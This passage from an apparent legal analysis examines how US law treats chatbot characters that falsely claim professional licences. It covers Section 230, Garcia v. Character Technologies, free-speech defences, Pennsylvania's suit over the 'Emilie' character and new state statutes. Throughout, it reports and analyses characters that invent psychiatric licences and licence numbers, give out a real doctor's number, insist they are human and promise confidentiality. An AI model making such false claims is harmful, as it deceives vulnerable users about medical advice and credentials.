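Suddeth, which the same judge decided on the same day, was about distribution. Two financial advisers said that scammers had used their likenesses in ads and that Meta's software had amplified the ads. The judge dismissed the claims because the scammers alone had chosen the false content and Meta's tools for spreading it were neutral. The case is closer to a complaint about Dr Mara's ranking than to one about Dr Mara's reply.

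The Suddeth case continued after March. The advisers filed a new complaint that drops their claims about the ads and alleges that the impersonation took place in WhatsApp group chats. According to *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026), Meta asked the court in May to dismiss that complaint too, and no decision had been reported by 7 August. Meta argues that users' private messages are plainly other people's content. That argument wouldn't help a character platform, because one of the two parties in a private chat with Dr Mara is the company's own model.

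Ryan is reassuring for platforms that want to use the checks described earlier. X didn't lose its protection by using AI to moderate content, so Character.AI should be able to screen creators' definitions with a language model without becoming responsible for what the model misses. But if the company filtered Dr Mara's replies, it would be moderating its own words, and the filtering wouldn't make them someone else's.

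### Why no court has ruled on a character

Garcia v. Character Technologies, the suit by Sewell Setzer's mother, was the obvious opportunity for a court to rule on whether Section 230 covers what a character says. The court allowed most of the suit to proceed in May 2025, but Goldman's detailed account, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, describes no ruling on Section 230. Character.AI hadn't raised the defence, according to Fortune (2025), and the article's interviewee took this as a sign that AI companies doubt it would work.

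AI companies may also have a tactical reason to avoid raising Section 230, because a company that raises it and loses creates a precedent that every later plaintiff can cite. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that they have little reason to take that risk when they can win in other ways. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that in 2025 a Georgia court applied ordinary principles of fault and damages to throw out a claim against OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT. Plaintiffs also try to avoid the Section 230 question by suing over a product's design.

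The first ruling on whether Section 230 covers generated output may instead come from lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In one, three teenagers from Tennessee allege that Grok turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the case as a possible test of Section 230. KQED reports that xAI has asked the judge in another suit to pause the case while related criminal proceedings continue.

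A decision in either case would only partly help with Dr Mara. In the Grok cases someone supplied a real photograph, and the complaint is about what the model did to it. That is closer to a model altering a creator's text than to a model inventing a licence number. A court could also base its decision on facts specific to child abuse images and say little about conversation.

### California v. Meta and the cost of defending

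In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit made Section 230 less valuable to companies without changing what it covers. The ruling came in a group of thousands of lawsuits accusing social media companies of encouraging addictive behaviour. A trial judge had let many of the claims continue despite Section 230, and Meta appealed immediately.

In federal courts, a party normally has to wait for the final judgment before it can appeal. It can appeal a ruling earlier if the ruling conclusively settles an important question, is completely separate from the merits, and would be effectively impossible to review later. A right not to stand trial can meet the last condition because it is lost once the trial takes place, but a defence to liability can't, because an appeal court can still overturn the judgment.

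The court decided that Section 230 is only a defence to liability. Meta cited the clause that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. The judges read this as a rule about which state laws survive, and noted that Congress has used much more explicit words when it wanted to spare someone a trial. They agreed with the Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have addressed the question directly.

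A company can still ask a judge to dismiss a case under Section 230 at the outset, and Meta won Suddeth that way. But if the judge refuses, the company has to produce evidence and perhaps go through a trial before it can appeal, unless it gets permission to appeal sooner. Meta had asked for that permission after an earlier ruling in the same litigation, and the trial judge denied it.

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the ruling will hurt services much smaller than Meta and lead them to take down lawful speech. This concern is realistic. If fighting a weak claim to judgment costs $2 million, a small character platform might sensibly settle for $1 million, or ban every therapist character to avoid another claim.

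Kozinski's opinion offers critics some support. It says that in close cases Section 230 should protect websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles", not merely from losing them. The 2026 panel responded to similar language in the court's older cases by saying that none of those cases had considered whether a company could appeal immediately, so they didn't settle the point.

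When a character falsely claims a licence, the change probably helps users. Whether the creator or the model wrote the claim is a question of fact, and a judge who must accept the user's allegations often cannot dismiss the case at the start. The user's lawyers can then ask for the hidden Definition, the full prompt and the company's instructions to the model. Before August, a platform in the western states could have tried to delay this by appealing.

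The ruling binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. State courts have their own rules about when a party may appeal.

### Congress and a court in Munich

Congress could settle the question by amending Section 230. Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act of 2023 would have excluded generative AI from its protection. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass the bill without a full vote that December, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Congress doesn't seem to have resolved the matter since then, as Crowell & Moring still described the treatment of generative AI as an open question in August 2026.

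Hawley's wording was also broader than Dr Mara's case requires. It would have removed protection from any claim based on conduct that involved a service's use or provision of generative AI. A character platform provides generative AI in everything it does, so it might have lost protection for a creator's tagline as well as for the model's replies. A narrower amendment could say that a service is the provider of any statement its model generates, except where the model reproduces what someone else wrote. The listing would stay protected, and the platform would be responsible for the invented licence number, although courts would still have to decide how close a paraphrase must be to count as reproduction.

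Germany has no equivalent of Section 230. In 2026, a Munich court ruled that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a model writes above search results, are Google's own statements.

The ruling contradicts Miers' comparison with search engines. An overview draws on pages that other people wrote, so Google can more plausibly claim to be passing on third-party information than Character.AI can when its model makes up a licence number.

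The comparison isn't perfect. Google runs both the search engine and the model behind an AI Overview, and no outside creator has told the model to play a psychiatrist. A German court could still decide that a reply that closely follows a creator's script is partly the creator's own statement.

In Britain, Ofcom classes replies from user-created characters as "user-generated content". That label would help the platform in an American court, because Section 230 protects companies from liability for content their users generate.

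## Free speech and product liability defences

If Section 230 doesn't cover Dr Mara's false answer, the platform has other defences. It can argue that the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, protects the answer, or that users should have taken it as fiction. Against a product liability claim, which seeks to hold a manufacturer responsible for injuries from a defective product, it can argue that a chatbot app isn't a product. Garcia v. Character Technologies is the main test of these arguments so far.

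### What the judge decided in Garcia

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), and she ruled on 20 May 2025. She had to take Garcia's allegations as true, so she decided only which claims could continue.

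Sewell had mostly talked to characters from Game of Thrones, but also to one described as a "licensed CBT therapist". Garcia alleged that the company designed its characters to seem human. They stuttered, appeared to type, and often insisted that they were real people.

| Claim | Main objection from the defendants | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The app is a service | Allowed for design defects only |
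| Negligence | The company owed Sewell no duty of care | Allowed |
| Negligence through breaking a child protection law | The chats didn't simulate sexual activity | Allowed |
| Failure to warn | Nothing suggests that Garcia would have heeded a warning | Allowed |
| Deceptive trade practices | The alleged deception didn't harm Sewell | Allowed |
| Unjust enrichment | Sewell got premium features for his money | Allowed |
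| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct wasn't outrageous or aimed at Garcia | Dismissed |

Conway also dismissed Alphabet, at Garcia's request, and allowed the founders to argue again later that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Google stayed in the case because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to Character.AI and supplied computing services that the app couldn't run without. If so, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component and for knowingly helping Character Technologies.

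Some accounts describe this order as a rejection of Section 230. That is wrong, since none of its 49 pages mentions the law.

### Whether a character's output is speech

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive what characters say. Relying on users' rights was tactically useful because a company that presents itself as the speaker can't easily argue later, under Section 230, that someone else provided the words.

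Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. Courts often let sellers rely on their customers' rights in this way. She compared the company to a beer seller who had challenged a law that let young women but not young men buy beer.

The company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to video game characters and to people on social media, since the First Amendment applies to both. Conway said the company hadn't explained how its characters were like either. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and she wanted to know whether a language model's output is expressive in the same way.

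Conway took guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 case about social media moderation. Barrett had asked whether a person still makes an expressive choice if a platform uses a language model to determine which posts are "hateful" and remove them. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like that situation. She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, which left the company free to raise the argument again with evidence.

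Free speech groups objected to the ruling. CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) and FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) both supported an immediate appeal. FIRE's brief called the court's analysis "cursory" and argued that language models are inherently expressive. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised the ruling. Garcia's lawyers had argued that the First Amendment protects speech but not a chatbot's text predictions, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025).

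The critics have a good point that Conway let the company rely on its users' right to hear speech, but then looked for a person who had made an expressive choice, which is a question about speakers. If only the speaker mattered, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and their users could not object on free speech grounds.

Her approach makes more sense for the licence number PX20417. A creator chose to write a psychiatrist and a greeting, but no person chose that number. The free speech and Section 230 defences are therefore weakest for the invented claim.

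### The settlement

No appeal court resolved the disagreement. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 (Law360, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). Moen (2026) reports in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a summary of court records published by an app maker, that the agreement was part of a wider settlement with many families. A California probate court approved it in July, and a referee approved the individual agreements on 11 October, the day before Character.AI filed for bankruptcy.

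Garcia dismissed her case with prejudice on 15 October, so she can't bring the same claims again. Three other family suits ended the same way that month. The terms don't appear in the court record. Moen found that, as of 25 October, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

The speech question may come up next in a case against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband, and argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company.

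### Can a state ban false claims to a licence?

If a state forbids chatbot characters to say that they hold a professional licence, and courts decide that the characters' replies are speech, the law would restrict speech because of its content. Courts normally uphold such a law only if it passes strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The state must prove that the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests".

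The claim isn't exempt from this test just because it is false. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), a member of a California water board had falsely said at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck down the federal law that made this lie a crime. The government had cited old laws against fraud and defamation to argue for a general power to punish false statements, but the Court refused to recognise one.

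Alvarez's lie was a boast that didn't seem to bring him money or any other benefit. Dr Mara's answer is much closer to fraud, because it goes to someone deciding whether to trust advice about medication, on a service that earns money from the conversation. Fraud is one of the few kinds of speech that a state may restrict because of its content without automatically facing strict scrutiny.

Fraud usually requires that someone knowingly makes a false statement to get another person to rely on it, and that the other person is harmed by doing so. A user who takes a dose because Dr Mara claims to be a psychiatrist could show reliance and harm. Knowledge is harder to prove, because the model has no dishonest purpose in the legal sense and the creator never saw the reply. It would be easiest to prove against the company, especially since the company learned from the Consumer Federation of America's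 2025 complaint that its characters invent licences. A court might still decide that the company's general knowledge of such lies doesn't mean it knowingly told this one.

Defamation is another traditional exception, and at least one defamation suit over an AI's false statements is moving forward. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's case against Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

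### Professional speech from NIFLA to Chiles

States have also argued that they need more freedom to regulate what professionals say. The Supreme Court rejected this as a general rule in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), a case about notices that California required from crisis pregnancy clinics. But it accepted that a state can require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts in commercial speech, and can regulate conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech.

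The case is also a warning for states that want to require disclaimers. California had told clinics without a medical licence to say so in their notices and advertising. The Court found this requirement probably unconstitutional because it was too burdensome and the state hadn't shown that clients were mistaken about the clinics. A state that required a similar notice for Dr Mara could point to tests in which characters lied about licences, but it would have no good measure of how many users believe the characters.

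The Supreme Court of the United States returned to professional speech in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), decided on 31 March. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treated clients only by talking to them, challenged a state law against conversion therapy for minors. The law barred her from trying to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed her to support a client who was exploring their identity or undergoing gender transition. With one justice dissenting, the Court held that the law, as applied to her, favoured one viewpoint over another and that the lower courts had reviewed it too leniently. It reasoned that calling her speech treatment did not make it conduct.

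Platforms could use this decision to challenge state bans on AI therapy. They can argue that if a counsellor's advice is still speech when it is also treatment, Dr Mara's advice is speech too. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026), the ruling is likely to matter well beyond conversion therapy. A critic in Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* thinks it "dramatically shrinks" the power to limit what professionals say.

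But a ban on all AI therapy doesn't necessarily favour one view of how to treat depression. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law that restricts speech on a subject without taking sides would raise "a different and more difficult question". A state would have a better chance of defending such a law than Colorado had.

Chiles helps platforms much less when a character falsely claims to hold a licence. The Court observed that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications people need to practise, and it distinguished this from telling professionals what opinions to express. A ban on false claims to a licence protects those qualification rules without taking a side in any medical debate.

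The Court didn't rule on such a ban, and it wants states to show a long history for any new exception. Its opinion suggests that the first state law licensing counsellors dates only from 1976, so a state might find it easier to defend a rule about psychiatrists, who are doctors, than one about licensed counsellors. The state could reply that the regulation of fraud is much older than either licence.

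A lawsuit by an injured user may raise fewer free speech problems than a ban. In Chiles, the Court noted that malpractice claims require proof of an injury caused by a breach of duty, which leaves more room for protected speech than a law that punishes speech whether or not it causes harm. A user who sued over Dr Mara's advice would also have to prove an injury.

### Dr Mara with and without a disclaimer

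The table applies these cases to Dr Mara, assuming her replies count as speech. No court has ruled on any of these situations.

| Notice on the screen | Licence claim in an obvious story | Licence claim in reply to a sincere question |
|---|---|---|
| None | The First Amendment protects it | A state can probably forbid it |
| "Characters are fiction" | The First Amendment protects it | A state can probably forbid it, but reliance is harder to prove |
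| "This character has no professional licence", next to the reply | The First Amendment protects it | A state would struggle to show deception |

A state that banned every claim to a licence, with no exception for fiction, would probably lose a free speech challenge. For the same reason, Pennsylvania's argument that the title "psychiatrist" is enough by itself is riskier than its complaint about Emilie's licence number.

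The general notice helps the platform argue that the user knew the claim was invented. That argument fails if the user asks, "I know it says you're fiction, but are you really licensed?" and Dr Mara still says yes. Even the specific notice might not protect the platform if Dr Mara dismisses it as a legal formality.

A platform might also argue that a ban is unnecessary because anyone can look up a licence. In Alvarez, four justices suggested that a public database of medal holders could expose false claims. Licensing boards' registers could do the same for a licence number such as PX20417. But someone who is ill and trusts the character as their psychiatrist is unlikely to check the register, and may take the medication before doing so.

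### When the fiction defence works

An actor who plays a doctor isn't lying to the audience. But if someone in the front row collapses during the play and a relative shouts, "Are you a doctor?", the actor would be lying to say yes. The same line was harmless a minute earlier as part of the play, but now it answers a real question about the actor.

Nothing in Dr Mara's chat marks where the fiction stops. The story, the user's symptoms and the question about a licence all appear in the same window, so a court would have to decide from the conversation whether a reasonable user would have taken the answer as part of the story.

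Evidence that the user was role-playing would support the platform. The user might have written as an invented patient with a different name and age, described scenes in a made-up hospital, or told Dr Mara what to say next. In a chat like that, the character's claim to be licensed is no more deceptive than any other fictional detail.

The defence would be much weaker if there were evidence that the user had named a drug they were really taking, asked how to check the licence, or come back the next day to report side effects. Emilie's description, "You are her patient", could support either side. The platform's own messages matter too, such as Character.AI's email saying "Therapy bot sent you a message", which arrived outside the chat, where the user wasn't playing a part.

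In *Garcia*, Conway accepted that characters that insisted they were real, and others with labels such as "Psychologist", could amount to deceptive conduct. The claim survived even though Daenerys Targaryen is a famous fictional queen, because Garcia alleged that Sewell was too young to understand that the character wasn't real.

However, Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters had licences. The deception claim survived because of the characters' human-like design. Dr Mara's user would need to specifically allege that they believed the licence was real and explain what they did as a result. An adult would also find it harder than a 14-year-old to argue that they couldn't tell fact from fiction.

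### What a product claim can reach

Courts have long refused to treat ideas and words as products. Conway's order cites failed product liability claims over a video game that a mother blamed for her son's stabbing, over Dungeons & Dragons books, and over films, games and websites that plaintiffs blamed for killings. But it also cites a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit someone, allegedly while distracted by the company's app. That court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about a defect in the app rather than any idea it expressed.

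Conway made the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about design choices including the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to filter out indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

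That reasoning could be applied too broadly, because every harmful sentence reaches the user through some design choice. A clearer test would be whether the company could fix the defect without changing what the character says. The table applies this test to Dr Mara.

| Alleged defect | Can the company fix it without changing the character's words? | Link to harm from the false licence |
|---|---|---|
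| No age check | Yes | Strong if the user is a child, none if the user is an adult |
| No reporting tool | Yes | Weak, because a user who believes the claim won't report it |
| Human mannerisms | Partly, for example by removing the typing signal | Moderate, because they make the character seem like a person |
| No break from role | Not if the character has to say something different | Strong |

For an adult user, the defect most closely related to the harm is the character's failure to break from its role. The obvious remedy is a different reply, so a claim based on this defect looks like a complaint about the character's words. The defects that most clearly concern design are the least related to the harm.

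The user's lawyers could avoid this problem by arguing that the app lacks a safety feature separate from the character's speech. For example, the app could detect a question about a licence, pause the chat, and show a message from the company. Dr Mara's lines would stay the same, so the missing feature would be more like a design defect than a fault in the dialogue. The company could reply that the feature is needed only because of what Dr Mara says. No court seems to have decided which description is right.

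If the user instead argues that the sentence "I'm licensed in Pennsylvania" is itself the defect, the platform can cite the failed claims over games and books. The user can answer that those works expressed ideas and told stories, while a fake licence number in reply to a sincere question does neither. The distinction is fair, but it fits a claim for deception or negligence better than one for a defective product. In Garcia, the negligence claim didn't depend on whether the app was a product. Conway found it enough, at that stage, that the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk it could control.

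A claim that the company failed to warn users has a different weakness. Under the Florida law that Conway applied, a plaintiff who didn't read a product's warning can't blame its wording for the injury. A user who had stopped noticing Character.AI's standard warning could therefore lose, even if it was too vague to help. The user would do better to argue that the company should have shown a specific warning when Dr Mara claimed to have a licence.

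## Licensing boards, consumer law and new chatbot statutes

An injured user who sues over Dr Mara's false claim to be licensed must show that it caused them harm. Public bodies have three ways to act, often before anyone is hurt.

| | Licensing law | Consumer protection law | New chatbot statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | A licensing board or the state department behind it | A state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Depends on the statute: an attorney general, a state agency, a board or sometimes a user |
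| What they must prove | Someone practised, or held themselves out as authorised to practise, without a licence | A business misled consumers about something important to them | The company broke a specific rule, for example by leaving out a notice |
| Against whom | Whoever practised or held themselves out | The business | Usually the company that develops or runs the chatbot |
| Main remedy | An injunction (a court order to stop) | An injunction, penalties and sometimes refunds | Penalties, an injunction or damages |

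### Pennsylvania's investigator and Emilie

On 1 May 2026, the Pennsylvania Department of State and its State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies under licensing law in the Commonwealth Court, a statewide court. Governor Shapiro's administration called it the first enforcement action of its kind announced by a US governor.

The complaint is based on one conversation. An investigator in Harrisburg opened a free Character.AI account with a state email address, searched for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie from the many results.

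Emilie offered an assessment and listed British credentials. The character also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia, and gave an invalid licence number, PS306189.

Emilie had about 45,500 interactions by 17 April. That is far above the median for Character.AI, but the most popular therapist character in the Consumer Federation of America's tests had about 1,000 times as many. The investigator evidently didn't need a famous character to get a false licence number.

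More worryingly, a chatbot gave the television station WNEP a real doctor's licence number, according to the station's headline in the Shapiro Administration's roundup of press coverage. A user who looked up that number would find a real entry in the register and might trust the character more. The doctor could also receive complaints about advice they never gave.

### What the state has to prove

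The complaint has a single count, under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act. The Act prohibits four things for anyone who isn't a medical doctor:

1. practising medicine and surgery;
2. purporting to practise them;
3. using a title to hold oneself out as authorised to practise;
4. holding oneself out as authorised in any other way.

The state's clearest arguments fall under the last two. It argues that the title "psychiatrist" is enough by itself, and that giving a false licence number is a separate way of holding out. The Act's list of titles doesn't include "psychiatrist", but the list is only a set of examples.

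The state doesn't have to show that Emilie injured anyone, and the provisions cited in the complaint don't mention intent to deceive or a user who believed the claim. The board's case is therefore much easier to prove than a fraud case, which requires proof of all three.

The board's remedy is narrow. If the court finds unlawful practice, it must order the defendant to stop until licensed. That wording suits an unlicensed person, who could in theory qualify, better than a software company. The board's complaint includes no request for damages or a fine, although the Act allows other civil and criminal proceedings. The governor's office also announced that the state was seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continued.

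The effect of any injunction would depend heavily on its wording. The complaint asks the court to order the company to stop "engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery". The company might try to comply by deleting Emilie and a few hundred similar characters, but the model could still generate a false licence number for a new character. A more useful order would require the company to ask its medical characters about their licences in repeated test chats and report the results to the board.

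The board's authority is also limited to the professions it licenses. It covers Dr Mara because she claims to be a psychiatrist. A different body would handle a character that claims to be a counsellor, a social worker or a lawyer, and other states' boards would have to bring their own cases.

### Who is practising medicine?

The Medical Practice Act applies to a "person", and the character Emilie isn't one, so the state has to attribute her words to somebody. It chose the company and didn't sue the creator, who wrote "Doctor of psychiatry" in the public description and so may have used a medical title within the meaning of the Act.

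The complaint describes the company's role in two ways. It alleges in one passage that the company practises medicine by "allowing" a character to talk to the public while claiming to be a doctor, and in another that the company itself practises medicine "through the use of" its AI system.

This difference could decide the case. If the company's fault is allowing Emilie, it can reply that it only failed to remove something a user made, and Section 230 often blocks complaints of that kind. If the company itself practises through its software, the character's creator matters much less, because the company trained the model, ran it on its own servers and sent the reply to the investigator. Similarly, a clinic that presented an unlicensed person as a doctor would still be responsible even if a patient had suggested it.

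The second theory is stronger for the licence number than for the title, because a creator supplied the title, while the number probably came from the model. The state's lawyers would benefit from arguing the two points separately, since a court that rejected the argument about the title could still accept the one about the number.

Character.AI responds that nobody is practising a licensed profession. In a statement that News From The States published, the company described its characters as user-created fiction for entertainment and role-play. It pointed to disclaimers in every chat, including one that "users should not rely on Characters for any type of professional advice". According to the law firm Dechert, part of the argument is that a user who has been told a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

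That argument would be useful against an injured user but doesn't fit the Medical Practice Act well, because the board doesn't need to show that anyone relied on Emilie. The company would do better to argue that a fictional doctor doesn't count as holding out, although Emilie made the claim in reply to a question about a real state's licence.

There is also a practical objection to using licensing law. Boards know how to judge people, and their usual sanctions, such as suspending a licence, have no effect on a company that never had one. But this case only requires checking a licence number, which the board is well placed to do.

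### What the bankruptcy does to the case

The Commonwealth Court apparently had not ruled on the suit by early December 2026, and the company's bankruptcy could leave the court little to decide.

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Federal law exempts suits by governments enforcing their regulatory powers, although they generally can't use the exemption to collect money. Pennsylvania is seeking an injunction rather than money, so its case can probably continue.

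The sale of the platform is a bigger problem for the state. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, the company proposes to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law permits. If the sale closes, Character Technologies will no longer run the app, so ordering it to stop practising medicine would achieve very little. The new owner would still have to obey the Medical Practice Act, but Pennsylvania might have to bring a new case based on what characters say after the sale.

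The state has prepared for more cases by setting up a 12-member AI task force and taking complaints about chatbots by form, hotline and email. The governor has also proposed four new AI laws, which deal with age checks, self-harm and violence, sexual or violent content featuring children, and periodic reminders that the user is not talking to a human. None of them concerns false licences, and the administration seems to think that existing law already covers Emilie.

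### Consumer protection law

Every US state has a law against deceptive business practices, and the FTC enforces a federal one. The FTC generally has to show that a company's statement or conduct was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their decisions. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive them.

Consumer law covers more of Dr Mara's behaviour than licensing law does. A medical board might not be able to act on a promise of confidentiality, because such a promise isn't a claim to be a doctor. An attorney general can treat the promise as deceptive in itself, along with the company's own marketing and emails.

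Disclaimers are also less reliable as a defence. The FTC considers the overall impression a practice gives consumers. If the practice mainly affects a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. For a character that appears in searches for "psychiatry", that group could include many people who are ill.

Texas was the first state to use this approach against character platforms over professional claims. In August 2025 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta AI Studio had deceptively marketed themselves as mental health tools. Paxton's office said chatbots had impersonated licensed professionals, made up qualifications and claimed to offer private counselling, while the platforms' terms allowed the companies to log chats and use them for advertising. Texas law allows penalties of up to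 $10,000 per violation.

Kentucky went further and sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot. The suit is mostly about children, so a ruling might not mention false licences.

Part of Kentucky's case bears on therapist characters. According to Mondaq, the state accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its model and of hiding important facts about how it collected and used children's data. If Kentucky proves this, the company will find it harder to dismiss a character's promise of confidentiality as harmless fiction, because the company itself would have misled users about privacy. Kentucky wants changes to the company's practices as well as money, but the bankruptcy makes the money much harder to collect.

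Other states tried to negotiate. In October 2026, a coalition of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that their investigations had found possible violations, including some involving chatbots posing as licensed professionals. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the attorneys general had discussed terms with the company but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy. By then, only Kentucky's attorney general had sued.

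In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, ordering seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how theirs work. It asked how the companies develop and approve characters, test for harm, make money from engagement and use what people tell the chatbots. The answers could show whether anyone at Character.AI checks therapist characters before users can talk to them. But the inquiry is a study, so the FTC would have to open a separate case to penalize a company.

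The FTC has punished one company over an AI professional. DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order the FTC finalised in February 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop making such claims without evidence.

The case against DoNotPay was simpler because DoNotPay made the claim in its own advertising. To win a case about Dr Mara, the FTC would have to persuade a court that the model's reply was the company's own statement, or that the company deceived users by offering characters it knew would make false claims. The second argument may be easier because it doesn't depend on who wrote any particular sentence, and the 2025 complaint from the Consumer Federation of America put the company on notice.

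### What the new statutes forbid

Since 2025, several states have passed laws specifically for chatbots. Dechert lists Nevada, Illinois and, more recently, Tennessee among a growing number of states that restrict AI from providing mental and behavioural health services. California, Utah and New York have also passed laws that could apply to Dr Mara. The table describes the laws as their legislatures first passed them and includes one New York bill.

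| Law | Main rule | Does it reach a platform for a character a user made? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 (2025) | An AI system may not use terms that falsely imply a health care licence | Probably, because it covers companies that develop or deploy the system | Licensing boards; each use is a separate violation |
| California SB 243 (2025) | A companion chatbot must say it is AI if a reasonable person could think it is human | Yes, but it has no rule on licences | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
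| Illinois HB 1806 (2025) | Only licensed professionals may provide or offer therapy, including through AI | Possibly, if the platform "offers" therapy | State regulator; up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada AB 406 (2025) | An AI provider may not represent that its system is a therapist, psychiatrist or doctor | Probably for the model's replies, less clearly for the creator's text | State; up to $15,000 per violation |
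| Utah HB 452 (2025) | A mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI, including when a user asks | Possibly, if a reasonable person would think the character can provide therapy | State consumer agency; up to $2,500 per violation |
| New York companion law (2025) | An AI companion must remind users that it isn't human | Yes, but it has no rule on licences | Attorney general; up to $15,000 per day |
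| New York S7263A (2026 bill) | Would hold operators liable when chatbots act as licensed professionals | Probably | Attorney general; up to $15,000 per day |

California's AB 489 comes closest to banning the credential claim. The state already had laws against using medical titles without a licence, and AB 489 applies them to companies whose AI uses those titles in its advertising or "functionality". It also prohibits any suggestion that a licensed human is providing the advice. Dr Mara's "Yes, I'm licensed" seems to break the rule on titles and perhaps the one on suggesting a licensed human.

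The word "functionality" makes the law easier to apply to characters. A company could argue that Dr Mara's tagline is text written by a user, not the company's advertising, but it would be hard to deny that what the character says in a chat is part of how the system functions. The law doesn't explain how to treat fiction, though. Read literally, it might cover the surgeon in a hospital drama, and a court would probably have to narrow it.

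Nevada's law is almost as direct. It covers claims that an AI system, or any "avatar or embodiment" of it, is a provider of mental health care, and that phrase reasonably describes Dr Mara. But the AI provider has to make the claim. Nevada has a strong case if a court treats the model's reply as the AI provider's own statement. If only the creator called the character a "psychiatrist", the AI provider can argue that it made no such claim.

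Nevada also bans AI systems specifically programmed to provide mental health care. Character.AI would say that it hasn't programmed its model for that purpose, since it is a general role-play model. The state could reply that Dr Mara's definition, which tells the model to ask about sleep, mood and appetite, is a kind of programming. That argument makes the creator look more responsible than the company, and it would be odd for the law's heaviest burden to fall on a hobbyist.

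Illinois takes the advice approach, so a character could break the law by providing therapy even if it never claims a licence, and might not break it by claiming a licence if it provides no therapy. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't purport to be therapy. A character called "Psychologist" that only listens could try to qualify for the peer support or self-help exemption, although its name makes that harder.

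The companion laws in California and New York, and to a large extent Utah's, mainly address whether users know they are talking to a machine. They would help a user who thinks Dr Mara is human, but they do much less for someone who knows she is software and believes that a psychiatrist checked her advice. Dr Mara could display every required reminder and still give a false licence number.

Under New York's amended bill S7263A, by contrast, operators "shall not waive or disclaim liability" by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot. If the bill became law, Character.AI could not use the defence in New York that it has offered in Pennsylvania. The state Senate passed the bill on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Assembly. As Dechert notes, the amended version no longer lets users sue, so enforcement would depend on the attorney general.

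Who can enforce these laws matters because attorneys general have limited staff and many other cases. California's SB 243 lets users sue, but only if they were injured. Its minimum damages of $1,000 per violation won't pay for much of a lawyer's time unless many users sue together or the court awards legal fees, as the law allows.

### Counting violations

The maximum penalties are hard to compare because the laws count violations differently. Suppose Dr Mara falsely claims a licence to 100 people in one state over ten days. If each claim is a violation, Nevada's maximum is 100 × $15,000, or $1.5 million. New York's bill would count violations by day, so its maximum would be 10 × $15,000, or $150,000, regardless of how many people received the claim.

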